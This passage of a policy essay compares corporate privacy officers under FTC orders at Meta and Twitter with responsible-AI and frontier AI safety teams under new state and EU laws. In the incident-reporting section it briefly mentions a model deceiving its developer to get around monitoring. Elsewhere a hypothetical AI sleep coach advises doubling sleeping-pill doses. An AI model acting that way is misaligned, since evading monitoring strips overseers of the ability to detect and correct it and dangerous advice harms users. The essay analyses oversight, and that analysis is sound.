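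Facebook also had to review every new or modified product for privacy before launch and record its decisions. The FTC's summary does not give the compliance officers a veto over launches. Their strongest leverage was probably the certificate, because the FTC would notice if an officer refused to sign it. But the certificate covered the program as a whole, so an officer who thought a feature was unwise but within the rules would have had no grounds for refusing to sign.

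The assessor now had to do its own sampling and testing instead of relying mainly on management's word, and this time it found faults. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook, by then renamed Meta, had broken the new order too, citing several gaps and weaknesses the assessor had found in the privacy program. The agency proposed barring Meta from launching anything new until the assessor confirmed in writing that no material gaps remained, which would have let an outsider hold up every launch.

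Meta called the proposal a "political stunt", according to MediaPost's *FTC Seeks To Prohibit Facebook From Harnessing Minors' Data*, and challenged it in court. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that Meta's lawyer argued that a federal court, not the FTC, had jurisdiction over the settlement. In April 2026 the government was asking that court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop the FTC from reopening the case, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening*. An officer who warned executives about the FTC in 2023 would have been right about the accusation, but nearly three years later Meta was still fighting over whether the agency could act on it.

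### Meta automates its reviews

Meta's reviewers nevertheless had real power for several years. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported that Meta could not send product updates to billions of users until risk assessors had approved them. Current and former employees said that Meta had to do privacy reviews because of the FTC's oversight.

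Meta executives came to think that the reviews slowed launches. Huang reported in *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams' Sway Over Product Releases* that privacy teams would have less authority to delay products, and that product teams would have the final say over which privacy risks were acceptable. Internal documents that Allyn and Bond obtained in 2025 described a plan to automate up to 90 percent of risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" from an AI system, with a list of risks and requirements for addressing them. The team would then check for itself that it had met the requirements. People would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

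Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, auditing the results and keeping human experts for novel and complex issues. Michel Protti, its privacy chief for products, later defended the automation more fully in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* (2026). He wrote that Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year, that experts often spent hours gathering information just to start one, and that AI can now catch problems while engineers are still writing the code.

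That would be an advantage, because most developers with access to a privacy expert in the German laboratory study never asked a question, and an automatic check runs whether or not they ask. But Protti gives no figures for how often the system misses a problem.

The critics worried mainly about who would judge the risks. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta doesn't mainly evaluate them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had turned into "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Suppose Brightsleep's engineers don't know that an advertiser's ready-made code collects users' coordinates. They could fill in the questionnaire honestly and get approval, and an audit after launch would find the mistake only once the advertiser had the data. The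 internal documents also showed that Meta was considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people, which are hard to consider low-risk areas.

In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk team. Protti, Meta's privacy chief, announced the changes, and The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025) reports that he told employees automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". The reviewers below him lost power, but since he defended the changes himself, this was not a simple case of executives overruling a privacy officer.

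Meta still had most of the usual signs of a strong privacy office. It had spent $8 billion on privacy since 2019, according to Social Media Today, and says it has privacy teams embedded in its product groups. A survey that counted budgets, job titles and embedded staff could have missed that privacy staff had lost the power to delay a launch.

The order still required a review of every new product, so its text can't explain that loss. Allyn and Bond mention competition from TikTok and OpenAI, and Zuckerberg's efforts to win favour with President Trump. They also report that Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would keep control of decisions about products and data for users in the European Union. This suggests that the law, or fear of its enforcement, still protected some of the old process there, but it doesn't show whether vague duties contributed.

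Meta's staff continued to forecast what critics would do. According to The Independent's *Meta plans to add facial recognition software to its glasses*, a leaked memo proposed launching the feature when civil society groups "would have their resources focused on other concerns". Meta's staff used this forecast to propose when to launch, whereas the privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan studied used such forecasts to argue for changing products. Meta said it was still considering its options.

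In October 2025 the advocacy group Center for Digital Democracy (2025) urged the FTC to make sure Meta was carrying out the product reviews that the order required.

### Twitter loses its privacy chiefs

The FTC put Twitter under an order in 2011 after hackers got into its internal systems. In May 2022 Twitter paid a $150 million penalty and accepted a new 20-year order for targeting advertisements with phone numbers and email addresses that people had provided for account security. *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026), filed under the company's present name, X Corp., objects that Twitter had disclosed the practice itself in 2019 and that California courts later found its privacy policy allowed it.

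Another complaint in the petition is that the 2022 order let only a small group of designated officers make decisions about users' information. Formally, those officers had more control than most American CPOs. But Elon Musk bought Twitter that October and became its only director, so the officers had no committee of independent directors to appeal to, as a compliance officer at Meta did.

In early November Twitter laid off half its employees, including a team that oversaw the sharing of data with advertisers and researchers. Chief privacy officer Damien Kieran, chief information security officer Lea Kissner and chief compliance officer Marianne Fogarty resigned on November 9 and 10. Twitter was about to send the FTC a compliance report, according to The Record's *FTC tracking developments at Twitter with 'deep concern' after CISO resigns* (2022). Kissner publicly called leaving a "hard decision"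 but gave no reason. Axios' *DOJ* (2023) reports that several people left the privacy and security teams because they feared being asked to violate the order.

Resigning from Twitter was one way to refuse, and it brought press attention. The FTC said it was watching with "deep concern". But the resignations also removed three senior people who could have objected to the next decision. Engadget's *More Twitter privacy and security executives abandon ship* says engineers would reportedly take over responsibility for compliance.

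Musk's lawyer, Alex Spiro, tried to reassure the remaining staff. Fortune (2022) quotes him as telling them that compliance was "the company's burden" and "the company's liability". This may have comforted employees, but it also weakened one of their arguments for refusing an instruction, which was that they risked a personal penalty.

In September 2023 the Justice Department asked a court to make Musk testify. Fortune (2023) reports that the department's filing drew on depositions from Kieran, Kissner and a former security director, and described "a chaotic environment at the company". According to Gadgetblog's *FTC says Elon Musk ‘may have jeopardized data privacy and security’*, Kieran said Twitter had launched a paid service, Twitter Blue, so quickly that it didn't follow its normal privacy and security review process.

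### The employees who disobeyed Musk

Musk also invited selected journalists to examine Twitter's internal communications for the articles known as the Twitter Files. *FTC Says Twitter Staff Prevented Musk Violating Privacy Order* (Berg, 2024) reports that the FTC later told a congressional committee he had ordered staff to give some of them "full access to everything", with "no limits at all". Longtime security employees disobeyed. They put safeguards in place, and the journalists worked through employees who used the systems for them, according to the FTC's letter as quoted by the Sun Journal. The agency concluded that Musk's instructions would have violated the FTC's privacy order.

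The first articles appeared on December 2, about three weeks after Kieran resigned, so the security staff probably acted without a CPO to support them. They had practical control because somebody had to grant the journalists access. They could also cite an order that was risky to break, since Twitter had paid $150 million that year for breaking the previous one. Their solution still let Musk's journalists see internal material, which may have made it easier for him to accept.

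The FTC was defending its own investigation when it gave this account. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reports that House Republicans had accused the agency of trying to harass the company and particularly objected to the agency's questions about the Twitter Files. The FTC therefore had a motive to stress how serious the danger had been. However, it also gave Musk's company some credit by saying that employees prevented the violation.

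The accounting firm EY resigned as Twitter's assessor in early 2023. Its replacement, FTI Consulting, found no material noncompliance between May 2023 and May 2025, according to X Corp. X may well have rebuilt its privacy program, though PwC's assessment of Facebook is a reason for caution. FTI's finding also doesn't cover the months when the privacy chiefs left.

In May 2026 X asked the FTC to cancel the order or end it that year, saying it had cost the company nearly $17 million. The think tank TechFreedom (2026) saw merit in many of X's arguments and saw no good reason for orders to last 20 years by default. EPIC (2026) and 14 other groups urged the FTC to refuse, while 12 states supported X, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). If X succeeds, other technology companies will probably ask for the same, as Swift predicts in *X petition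 could drive changes to 20-year US FTC consent orders* (2026). Privacy staff at companies whose orders ended would lose the kind of document that Twitter's security employees had relied on.

The threat behind these orders also depends more on politics than it used to. In 2026 the Supreme Court ended the FTC commissioners' independence from the president, according to Law360's *The End Of An 'Independent' FTC*. A privacy officer trying to predict what the agency will do may now have to consider the relationship between the company's chief executive and the White House.

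Both companies were under orders that named them, so these conflicts are weak evidence of whether a vague statute gives privacy staff authority. They do support the idea that enforcement helps those staff. Twitter's employees resisted an instruction that would plainly have violated an order, and Meta's reviewers could delay products under a process that the FTC had required.

### Conflicts that nobody hears about

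Conflicts that privacy staff win quietly leave almost no public trace, so the Meta and Twitter cases are weak evidence that privacy staff usually lose. If Brightsleep's officer persuades the sales team to drop a deal, no users complain, no regulator investigates and no journalist receives a leaked memo.

Suppose privacy staff and executives clash 1,000 times a year across an industry, and the staff win 900 times. If one in ten defeats becomes public but only one in 300 victories does, newspapers will report ten defeats and three victories. A reader would think staff lose 77 percent of the time, when they lose 10 percent. If victories and defeats were equally likely to become public, the same 13 stories would be good evidence that staff usually lose. Nobody knows how likely victories or defeats are to become public, so nobody can calculate the true rate from the stories.

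The opposite bias is also possible, because staff may lose an argument over a practice that users never discover, or decide that objecting isn't worth the risk to their careers. Facebook's data sharing continued for years before the Cambridge Analytica scandal made it notorious. Most of what is publicly known about the security employees' success at Twitter comes from the government's investigation, through the Justice Department's 2023 court filing and the FTC's later letter to Congress.

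Twitter lost its whole privacy leadership within two weeks of a change of owner. At Meta, reviewers lost the power to delay products while the order that led to the reviews was still in force. These cases show that such things can happen, but they are weaker evidence of how often they do.

The FTC could find out more about how often Meta's privacy reviewers prevail. Its order requires Meta to document its privacy decisions and produce a quarterly report on its reviews, which the agency can request. If those records show which projects reviewers delayed, changed or rejected, the FTC could publish the totals for the years before and after automation without identifying any product. Meta does tens of thousands of reviews a year, so even a small drop in those totals would be visible.

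## Studies of responsible AI staff

Many companies have added AI to their privacy officers' duties. Others have hired separate staff to look for problems in AI products, such as unfair treatment of some groups or decisions that nobody can explain. Companies usually call this work responsible AI. Researchers have studied these staff more than any other successors to privacy officers. Until recently, the staff worked under few laws that dealt specifically with AI.

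### What 161 studies have in common

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies from 2019 to August 2025. The researchers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched academic databases for terms such as "fairness" and "red teaming", and followed citations until they found no new ones. They included only studies that collected evidence from people working on AI in industry, for example through interviews, surveys or workshops.

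The evidence is mostly what people say about their work. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two used controlled experiments. All nine reviewers had published research of this kind, and five worked at Microsoft, which sells AI products. Their conclusions are still unfavorable to the industry. More than 120 of the papers report that companies gave responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Researchers may have interviewed people at the same few large firms many times, so the number of papers doesn't show how many companies did this.

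Responsible AI work has become more formal. In studies from before 2023, people often tested for bias on their own initiative or after a public embarrassment. Later studies describe dedicated jobs, routine tests and steering committees, and some companies made good documentation part of employees' performance targets.

Companies assigned engineers to building models before responsible AI work, and product teams set deadlines that left time only for shallow tests. Review boards were rare and often lacked clear authority. In finance, recruitment and health care, where anti-discrimination or privacy laws already applied, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. Similarly, privacy officers rose in rank while the median privacy budget stayed flat.

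### Preparing for laws not yet in force

Deng and colleagues also found that the prospect of regulation can change companies before enforcement begins. Responsible AI staff warn executives that a product may soon have to meet legal requirements, such as those in the EU's AI Act. Executives respond by writing policies, creating staff positions and paying for reviews. The warning works best in companies that already have a legal or compliance department, because executives there are used to spending money on legal risk.

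If this is right, the claim about vague but enforced law needs a small amendment. An internal advocate's power depends on whether executives expect enforcement, and they can expect it before a regulator has brought any cases. The threat of a privacy statute may have helped the first CPOs in the same way in 2000. But executives can also quickly stop expecting enforcement, for instance if they start to think legislators will delay or weaken the law.

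The evidence for this finding comes largely from practitioners' own accounts. Companies were also under pressure from customers, competitors and scandals, so it is hard to say how much the expected laws contributed. Deng and colleagues cite Edelman and Waldman in acknowledging that a company seeking only symbolic compliance would create the same policies and posts.

### Ethics staff without authority

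*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known account of the earlier, less formal period. It is based on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former responsible AI staff at technology companies. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers.

The ethics staff said colleagues were friendly but didn't have to follow the staff's recommendations. Product managers controlled the time and money, and executives judged those managers on launches. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice president would support the team if it got in the way of a launch. Of six product managers at large technology companies who answered a separate question from the researchers, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

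Responsible AI staff relied on persuasion. One employee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams "make a better product". An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than limiting it, but he never saw such proof. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams. Ethics staff could lose the personal contacts they depended on with each reorganisation.

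Employees who raised problems could put themselves at risk. Dave (a pseudonym) had started his company's AI ethics work. He left because he expected to discover a fault just before a launch and have to tell the team to stop, with nothing to protect him if he did. Employees from groups that face discrimination often felt this pressure more. Several interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines. German data protection officers, by contrast, could cite a law against punishing them for their professional judgement.

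These interviews contradict the idea that vague law helps internal advocates. One social scientist said it was hard to win support for any particular measure when neither the law nor the research was clear. Engineers who tried tools for measuring fairness asked whether they had to score 80 percent or 85, and the ethics staff often had no answer. Many interviewees wanted regulation for its penalties and guidance, though some feared rules that would treat every product alike.

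Hickson's theory, in which power goes to those who can reduce a company's uncertainty, can explain the difference. The leading CPOs could point to the FTC's cases and predict the next one. The ethics staff had few such cases and couldn't tell engineers what would count as fair. Their position resembled that of the privacy managers in H. Jeff Smith's study.

The two groups of interviewees also differed in rank. The CPOs were senior managers, while Ali and colleagues mostly spoke to researchers, engineers and program managers. Dave complained that ethics workers often weren't senior enough to make the decisions expected of them. Some of the contrast between confident privacy officers and anxious ethics staff must come from this difference in rank.

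### Product managers and internal policies

Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product jobs for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*. All of them used generative AI at work or built it into products. Seventy-seven percent of those surveyed said that not knowing what "responsibility" looks like was a challenge. The managers saw themselves as carrying out standards set higher up, although other employees tend to think product managers decide whether an ethical problem stops a launch. Some managers assumed that another team had already checked the product.

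Clear internal policies seemed to help. People whose employer had a policy on responsible use of generative AI had about 14 times the odds of doing adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. This is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, so if 5 percent of people without a policy did such tests, about 43 percent of people with one would. The estimate is rough because only 14 percent of the sample, about 43 people, did any adversarial testing. Companies that care about safety may also be more likely both to write policies and to run tests.

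A company can have a clear internal policy under a vague law, as the leading CPOs' companies did. Ethics staff lacked the authority to write such a policy.

Clearer instructions may not be enough if employees think responsible AI has nothing to do with their work. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes what researchers found when they joined a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible AI processes. After watching meetings and interviewing staff, they concluded that dealing with employees' resistance to using the tools was more urgent than improving the tools.

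### A startup and the EU AI Act

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes what happened when one company's developers worked through a detailed AI law themselves. Simon Jarvers was the AI governance officer of the company, a startup that makes software for training and supporting industrial workers. None of its products counted as high-risk under the AI Act, but its leaders decided to prepare before the law required it, in case a future product was high-risk.

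Jarvers extracted 14 requirements from the Act. In November 2025, eight colleagues spent 90 minutes discussing how to meet them and placed each one on a chart of effort against impact. Their reactions fell into three groups:

- **Duties that matched something the developers wanted.** The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The developers already wanted such records so that they could trace the errors customers reported, and they installed one tool for both purposes.
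- **Duties the product already met.** The Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. A check showed that the product's labels and messages did this, so the company only had to write it down.
- **Duties that seemed pointless or unclear.** The developers considered the benefits of full technical documentation "negligible" apart from compliance. They also struggled to see what the rules on data governance required of a company that used other firms' models and trained none of its own.

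The last group is the most relevant here because it combines two opposite faults, detailed paperwork and legal ambiguity, both of which put the developers off. The Act promised small companies a simpler documentation form, but the form still didn't exist 18 months after enactment, so the startup couldn't tell whether to start work or wait.

The developers were most willing to act when they saw a benefit for users or themselves, and least willing when only an auditor seemed to benefit. An internal advocate can therefore present a legal duty as a way to fix something the team already dislikes. This method has limits because some safeguards exist to benefit outsiders who have no reason to trust the company.

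The ambiguity preserved the governance officer's role, because someone still had to interpret the law after the workshop and Jarvers remained responsible for compliance. But being the only person who could do the job did not necessarily give the officer influence. Seven of the eight participants still agreed that governance requirements competed with product quality for time and resources.

Jarvers designed the workshop, ran it and studied its results, and his colleagues may have been kind to him in the survey. A second researcher from outside the company reviewed the work, and an independent helper took notes. The study followed the results for only eight weeks, so it can't show whether the developers' interest lasted.

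### The Governance Inversion Hypothesis

*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) proposes that more AI regulation may leave companies with less control over their AI. Frimpong goes further than the idea of symbolic compliance, and argues that new committees and policies can do harm in four ways.

Suppose Brightsleep buys an AI sleep coach from a supplier and, to satisfy new rules, gives its legal, compliance, security and ethics teams a part in overseeing it. Authority is split, so nobody is sure who may switch the coach off. The ethics team publishes principles but has no veto, so its role is symbolic. The supplier updates the model whenever it likes, but Brightsleep remains responsible for the advice. When the coach starts telling users to double their dose of sleeping pills, each team waits for another to approve a shutdown.

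The example is plausible, but Frimpong doesn't test any of the paper's claims. Frimpong calls its six propositions exploratory and asks other researchers to measure them in different industries. Frimpong doesn't oppose regulation, and recommends giving governance staff real power to pause a system and having regulators check for that power instead of counting committees.

One of the propositions is close to circular because it predicts that companies with many formal structures and little concentrated authority are more likely to suffer "governance inversion", which Frimpong defines in nearly the same terms. The hypothesis also needs evidence of change over time, because a company with five committees and no control over its AI may have had no control before it set them up. It may depend on outside suppliers because models are expensive to build, regardless of the law.

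Evidence from privacy gives the hypothesis mixed support. Spanish privacy officers worked under strict, detailed rules and had little influence, but nobody has shown that they had more before the rules were introduced. Meta's case counts against the hypothesis, since its reviewers' power to delay products came from a process that an FTC order required. A fair test would compare who can suspend a faulty system, and how long it takes them, before and after a new law, both at companies the law covers and at similar ones it doesn't.

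### Has anyone compared vague and detailed AI rules?

None of these studies measures whether vague AI rules give internal staff more authority than detailed ones. The closest is an experiment on managers' intentions. *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than a thousand US managers and showed them randomly chosen information about AI regulation.

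According to *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?*, the researchers' Brookings summary, some managers read about a proposed general law that would make large firms assess their own AI systems. Others read about the agency that regulated their industry, about a privacy law like California's, or about existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights. A control group let the researchers measure the effect of each.

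All four kinds of information led managers to value safety more and to plan to use AI in fewer business processes. None made them more concerned about workers losing their jobs. All except the information about the privacy law led managers to shift two or three percentage points of a hypothetical AI budget into strategy, partly by cutting training. The researchers suspect that managers respond more readily to concrete problems, such as accidents, than to problems that are harder to measure, such as bias.

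Existing negligence law is vaguer than a statute requiring self-assessment, but the four texts also differed in subject, in who would enforce the law and in whether it was already in force, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of vagueness. The managers reported intentions, and nobody asked whether they would let a responsible AI officer overrule them.

Several patterns from privacy work recur in the other studies. Staff have more influence when they see a product early, companies put launch dates ahead of their advice, and reviews can turn into box-ticking. Deng and colleagues also cite research that credits Germany's tradition of works councils with helping AI ethics become established in companies there. The clearest difference is that leading CPOs said uncertainty gave them authority, while ethics staff and product managers said it held them back.

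Most of this research concerns ordinary products, such as systems for lending, hiring, medical care and recommendations to customers. Even generative AI was a minor subject in the papers Deng and colleagues reviewed. They list OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the places researchers still need to study. The evidence therefore includes little about the people whose job is to prevent severe harm from the most capable models.

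## Privacy officers and frontier AI safety teams compared

Frontier AI safety teams test a developer's most capable models for severe risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Premise 4 is that the conditions that helped privacy officers can also hold for these teams. Researchers have rarely studied the teams, so this premise has to rest on a comparison of the two groups' conditions.

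### What the new laws leave open

Three American states have passed laws on developers of the most capable AI models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, these laws are similar enough to serve as a national standard. The EU regulates these developers through its AI Act, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. All of these texts mix vague duties with checklists.

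| Law | Vague duties | Checklist duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a framework on ten safety topics and follow it | List each new model's release date, languages and intended uses | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, but "in detail" | Much the same, plus a disclosure statement every two years | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as California | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit | In force from January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
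| EU AI Act and Code | Assess and mitigate "systemic risks", and keep them "acceptable" | Notify the regulator of the framework and log every change to it | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

Under SB 53, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to describe how it approaches each of ten topics, including how it decides that a model could be dangerous and what safeguards it then applies. The law doesn't set a level of safety that a model must meet. An analysis for the California Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach". But the developer must comply with whatever it has written, and may not make materially misleading statements about it. The FTC held websites to their privacy policies in much the same way. A website could avoid enforcement by promising nothing, whereas a developer must address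 all ten topics, though its lawyers can keep each description general.

European law leaves more to interpret. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires developers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code calls for a "state-of-the-art" framework and lets each company propose and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk. Kwon and Casper (2026) point to further gaps in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. The California and New York laws require companies to say how they review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but don't define "extensively". Under the European rules, the company judges whether a model has changed enough to need a new assessment.

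Someone inside the company has to settle these questions, and it may not be the safety team. Today's General Counsel's *How GCs Can Get Ahead of California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence* presents SB 53 as a job for the company's top lawyer. But lawyers can't test whether a model would help someone make a weapon, so they depend on people who can. In Hickson's terms, the safety team can reduce an uncertainty that nobody else can, which should give it some power, provided executives care about the answer.

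State penalties put little pressure on large AI developers. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for a repeat violation. Their laws count a developer as "large" only if it earns more than $500 million a year, and at that size $1 million is about 18 hours of revenue. The European Commission poses a stronger threat. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers since August 2026 include demanding access to models and recalling them.

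Vague duties may also become more detailed. New York has created an office to apply the RAISE Act, and *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* lets that office write regulations and add reporting duties.

### Whether harm becomes visible in time

The FTC usually acted after a company had misused data, and other companies learned from the case. The same should be possible for some AI harms. For example, when a public chatbot gives dangerous instructions, users and researchers can notice, and journalists can write about it.

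This method is poorly suited to the harms that most worry safety teams. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. A penalty afterwards would come too late for the victims. Lawsuits might cost the company far more than the penalty, but a company can't pay more than it owns, so beyond that point the threat of lawsuits gives it no extra reason to prevent a worse disaster.

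Enforcement can still deter if near misses become known first. Kwon and Casper observe that a model used only inside the company produces no user reports or press coverage. Developers often give employees versions with fewer safeguards, and may let these models change code or start training runs. Regulators can't independently find out which internal systems exist.

Incident reporting is supposed to fill this gap, much as breach notification did for data theft. Developers must report faster than ChoicePoint did, within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York also requires a report if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt.

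But the RAISE Act defines an incident more narrowly in one respect than California's breach law, which applied as soon as an unauthorised person obtained the data. Under the RAISE Act, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a developer might not have to report that a foreign spy had stolen its best model.

Breach notices and AI incident reports also go to different people. ChoicePoint's letters went to its victims, but the New York Legislature exempted AI incident reports from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2028. California's first annual report is due on January 1, 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Because there are so few developers, a report with enough detail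 to be useful might reveal which company had the incident, so officials may keep it vague. Executives looking for a competitor that "got hit", as Kagan put it, would then learn nothing from it.

Publishing an account of how a model evaded its safeguards could help someone repeat the method, and companies may report more candidly if their reports stay confidential. The Code does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. But confidential reports help safety teams at other companies less than ChoicePoint's letters helped privacy officers.

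### Complaints from outside

Advocacy groups made vague privacy law riskier for companies by checking whether the companies kept their promises. They can do the same with AI developers' published safety frameworks. For example, if a framework requires outside testing before every release, anyone can notice when the developer's report on a new model mentions none.

Anyone may report an incident under the RAISE Act, but while the state must review reports from developers, it can choose whether to review those from the public. Neither New York nor California lets private groups sue over breaches of their frontier AI rules. Private groups couldn't sue under Section 5 either, but EPIC's complaints still caused trouble, mostly through publicity. Getting evidence is the harder problem, because an outsider can't easily see whether a developer cut its safety tests short, whereas EPIC could read DoubleClick's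 old privacy policies. Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security.

Employees can supply some of the missing evidence. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in a version from before the governor signed it, protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, with reports going to directors at least quarterly. Kwon and Casper list whistleblower protection in California's law but not in New York's. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code found European whistleblower protection inadequate and asked the Commission's AI Office to open a dedicated channel.

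A safety lead could therefore warn executives that someone might report them, as privacy officers warned of complaints. But the report would likely come from the lead's own team, so the warning may sound like a threat.

### A profession spread over a few companies

Hundreds of thousands of organisations have registered a data protection officer. The chairs of the Code assumed that its safety chapter would cover only 5 to 15 companies. They asked the Commission to keep the number small because a fixed threshold of computing power might soon cover hundreds of models.

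There are too few frontier AI developers to produce many enforcement cases. If a regulator acted against two of ten developers every year, safety staff would still have far fewer cases to study than privacy lawyers had in the FTC's settlements. But each developer would face a much higher risk of enforcement than an ordinary business faced from the FTC's small privacy division. The chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 officials, or about 7 to 20 for each company.

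The small number of frontier AI developers would let officials talk to each one at length. Australian nursing-home inspectors gave broad words a fairly settled meaning through this kind of discussion. Kaplow's analysis also favours standards over rules when there are few companies and their situations vary. In this respect, a vague duty may suit frontier AI better than it suited privacy.

Privacy officers also learned from each other, partly because a scandal at one company hurt its competitors. AI developers should have a similar reason to learn from each other, since an accident at one could lead legislators to restrict them all. The Code's signatories recognise the benefits of sharing methods and infrastructure for testing models. They may also use estimates made jointly with other companies to forecast how soon their models will reach a new level of risk.

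Safety teams have a harder time sharing their work than privacy officers do. A consent form reveals little that a competitor could use, but a detailed capability test may reveal how good a model is. Publishing a test for weapons knowledge can also be dangerous. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, write that competition between companies, and between the United States and China, pushes developers to move fast. Safety teams will probably share general methods more readily than results from an unreleased model, even though other teams would most like to see those results.

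### Asking for a delay

Tarnwell, a hypothetical AI developer, plans to release a model on Monday. Its safety lead wants six more weeks to find out whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. Executives expect the delay to cost $120 million in sales lost to a rival.

Suppose the law requires Tarnwell to "assess and mitigate" severe risks, and a regulator can recall the model, which would cost Tarnwell $2 billion. If the safety lead persuades executives that six weeks of testing would cut the chance of a recall from 10 percent to 2 percent, the delay saves $160 million in expected losses and is worth its cost. If the executives think testing would only cut the chance from 3 percent to 1 percent, the delay saves $40 million in expected losses and they release on Monday. A privacy officer could use recent cases to argue about those percentages, but in 2026 the safety lead has almost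 none to cite.

If the law instead required only a report giving the model's release date, languages and intended uses, with a summary of any risk tests, Tarnwell could truthfully write that its pathogen tests were unfinished, publish the report and release the model on time. The safety lead would have no legal argument for delay. But a better checklist would help the lead more than the vague duty. If the law named the pathogen test and banned release until the company had finished it, executives would have to wait even if they thought the lead was exaggerating the risk.

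SB 53 falls between these cases. If Tarnwell promised in its framework to finish such tests before release, the lead can point out that releasing on Monday would break the law. But the penalty would be tiny compared with $120 million. Executives could also rewrite the framework, as long as they published the new version and a justification within 30 days. Having to justify the change in public might worry them more than the penalty.

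Brightsleep's privacy officer had an easier request, because the sales team could leave out the locations and still launch the app on time. A safety lead can sometimes suggest something similar, such as adding a filter or giving the model only to trusted customers at first. Gomez and colleagues think that checks on access controls and monitoring disrupt releases less than tests of the model itself, which may require a delay. But if nobody knows whether the model is dangerous, finding out takes time. Delaying the release may also not reduce the risk inside the company if employees keep using the model during the tests.

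### Measuring safety

Privacy officers had no agreed measure of privacy, but they had accepted practices, such as encrypting data or asking for consent. Safety teams have fewer such practices. Gomez and colleagues describe evaluation methods and standards as still immature. A filter that blocks dangerous answers this month may fail next month if someone finds a new way around it.

This could strengthen safety staff, since executives have to rely on their judgement. It could also weaken them, as it weakened the AI ethics staff whom engineers asked for a passing score. Which effect is stronger probably depends on who has the burden of proof. When the evidence is unclear, the safety lead is in a stronger position if Tarnwell must show that a model is acceptably safe before releasing it, while the executives are if the lead must show that it is dangerous.

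The Code may supply some of the missing practices. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code could serve as a minimum standard and shape expectations beyond Europe. A safety lead could then argue that a company which skips a widely used test is no longer "state-of-the-art", much as security staff cite industry practice to make their case. Companies would still have a large influence on what became standard practice.

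### Safety work as a defence against regulation

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can use protective technologies to fend off regulation. They build on the work of legal scholar Tim Wu, who studied file-sharing networks and distinguished between using technology to avoid a law and trying to change that law.

In their privacy examples, protecting data can also help a company avoid giving others access to it. A messaging company that encrypts messages so that it can't read them protects its users and avoids costly disputes over government demands for those messages. Google told the EU that prioritizing privacy technologies would make it hard to provide the direct access to datasets that a draft of the AI Act required.

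The safety examples are about influencing future law. In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to an earlier California bill by calling the "nascency" of AI evaluation a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had argued in 2023 that governments should help "nascent" evaluation methods to mature. According to Yew and Judge, such arguments make companies the technical authorities on safety and steer legislators towards voluntary commitments.

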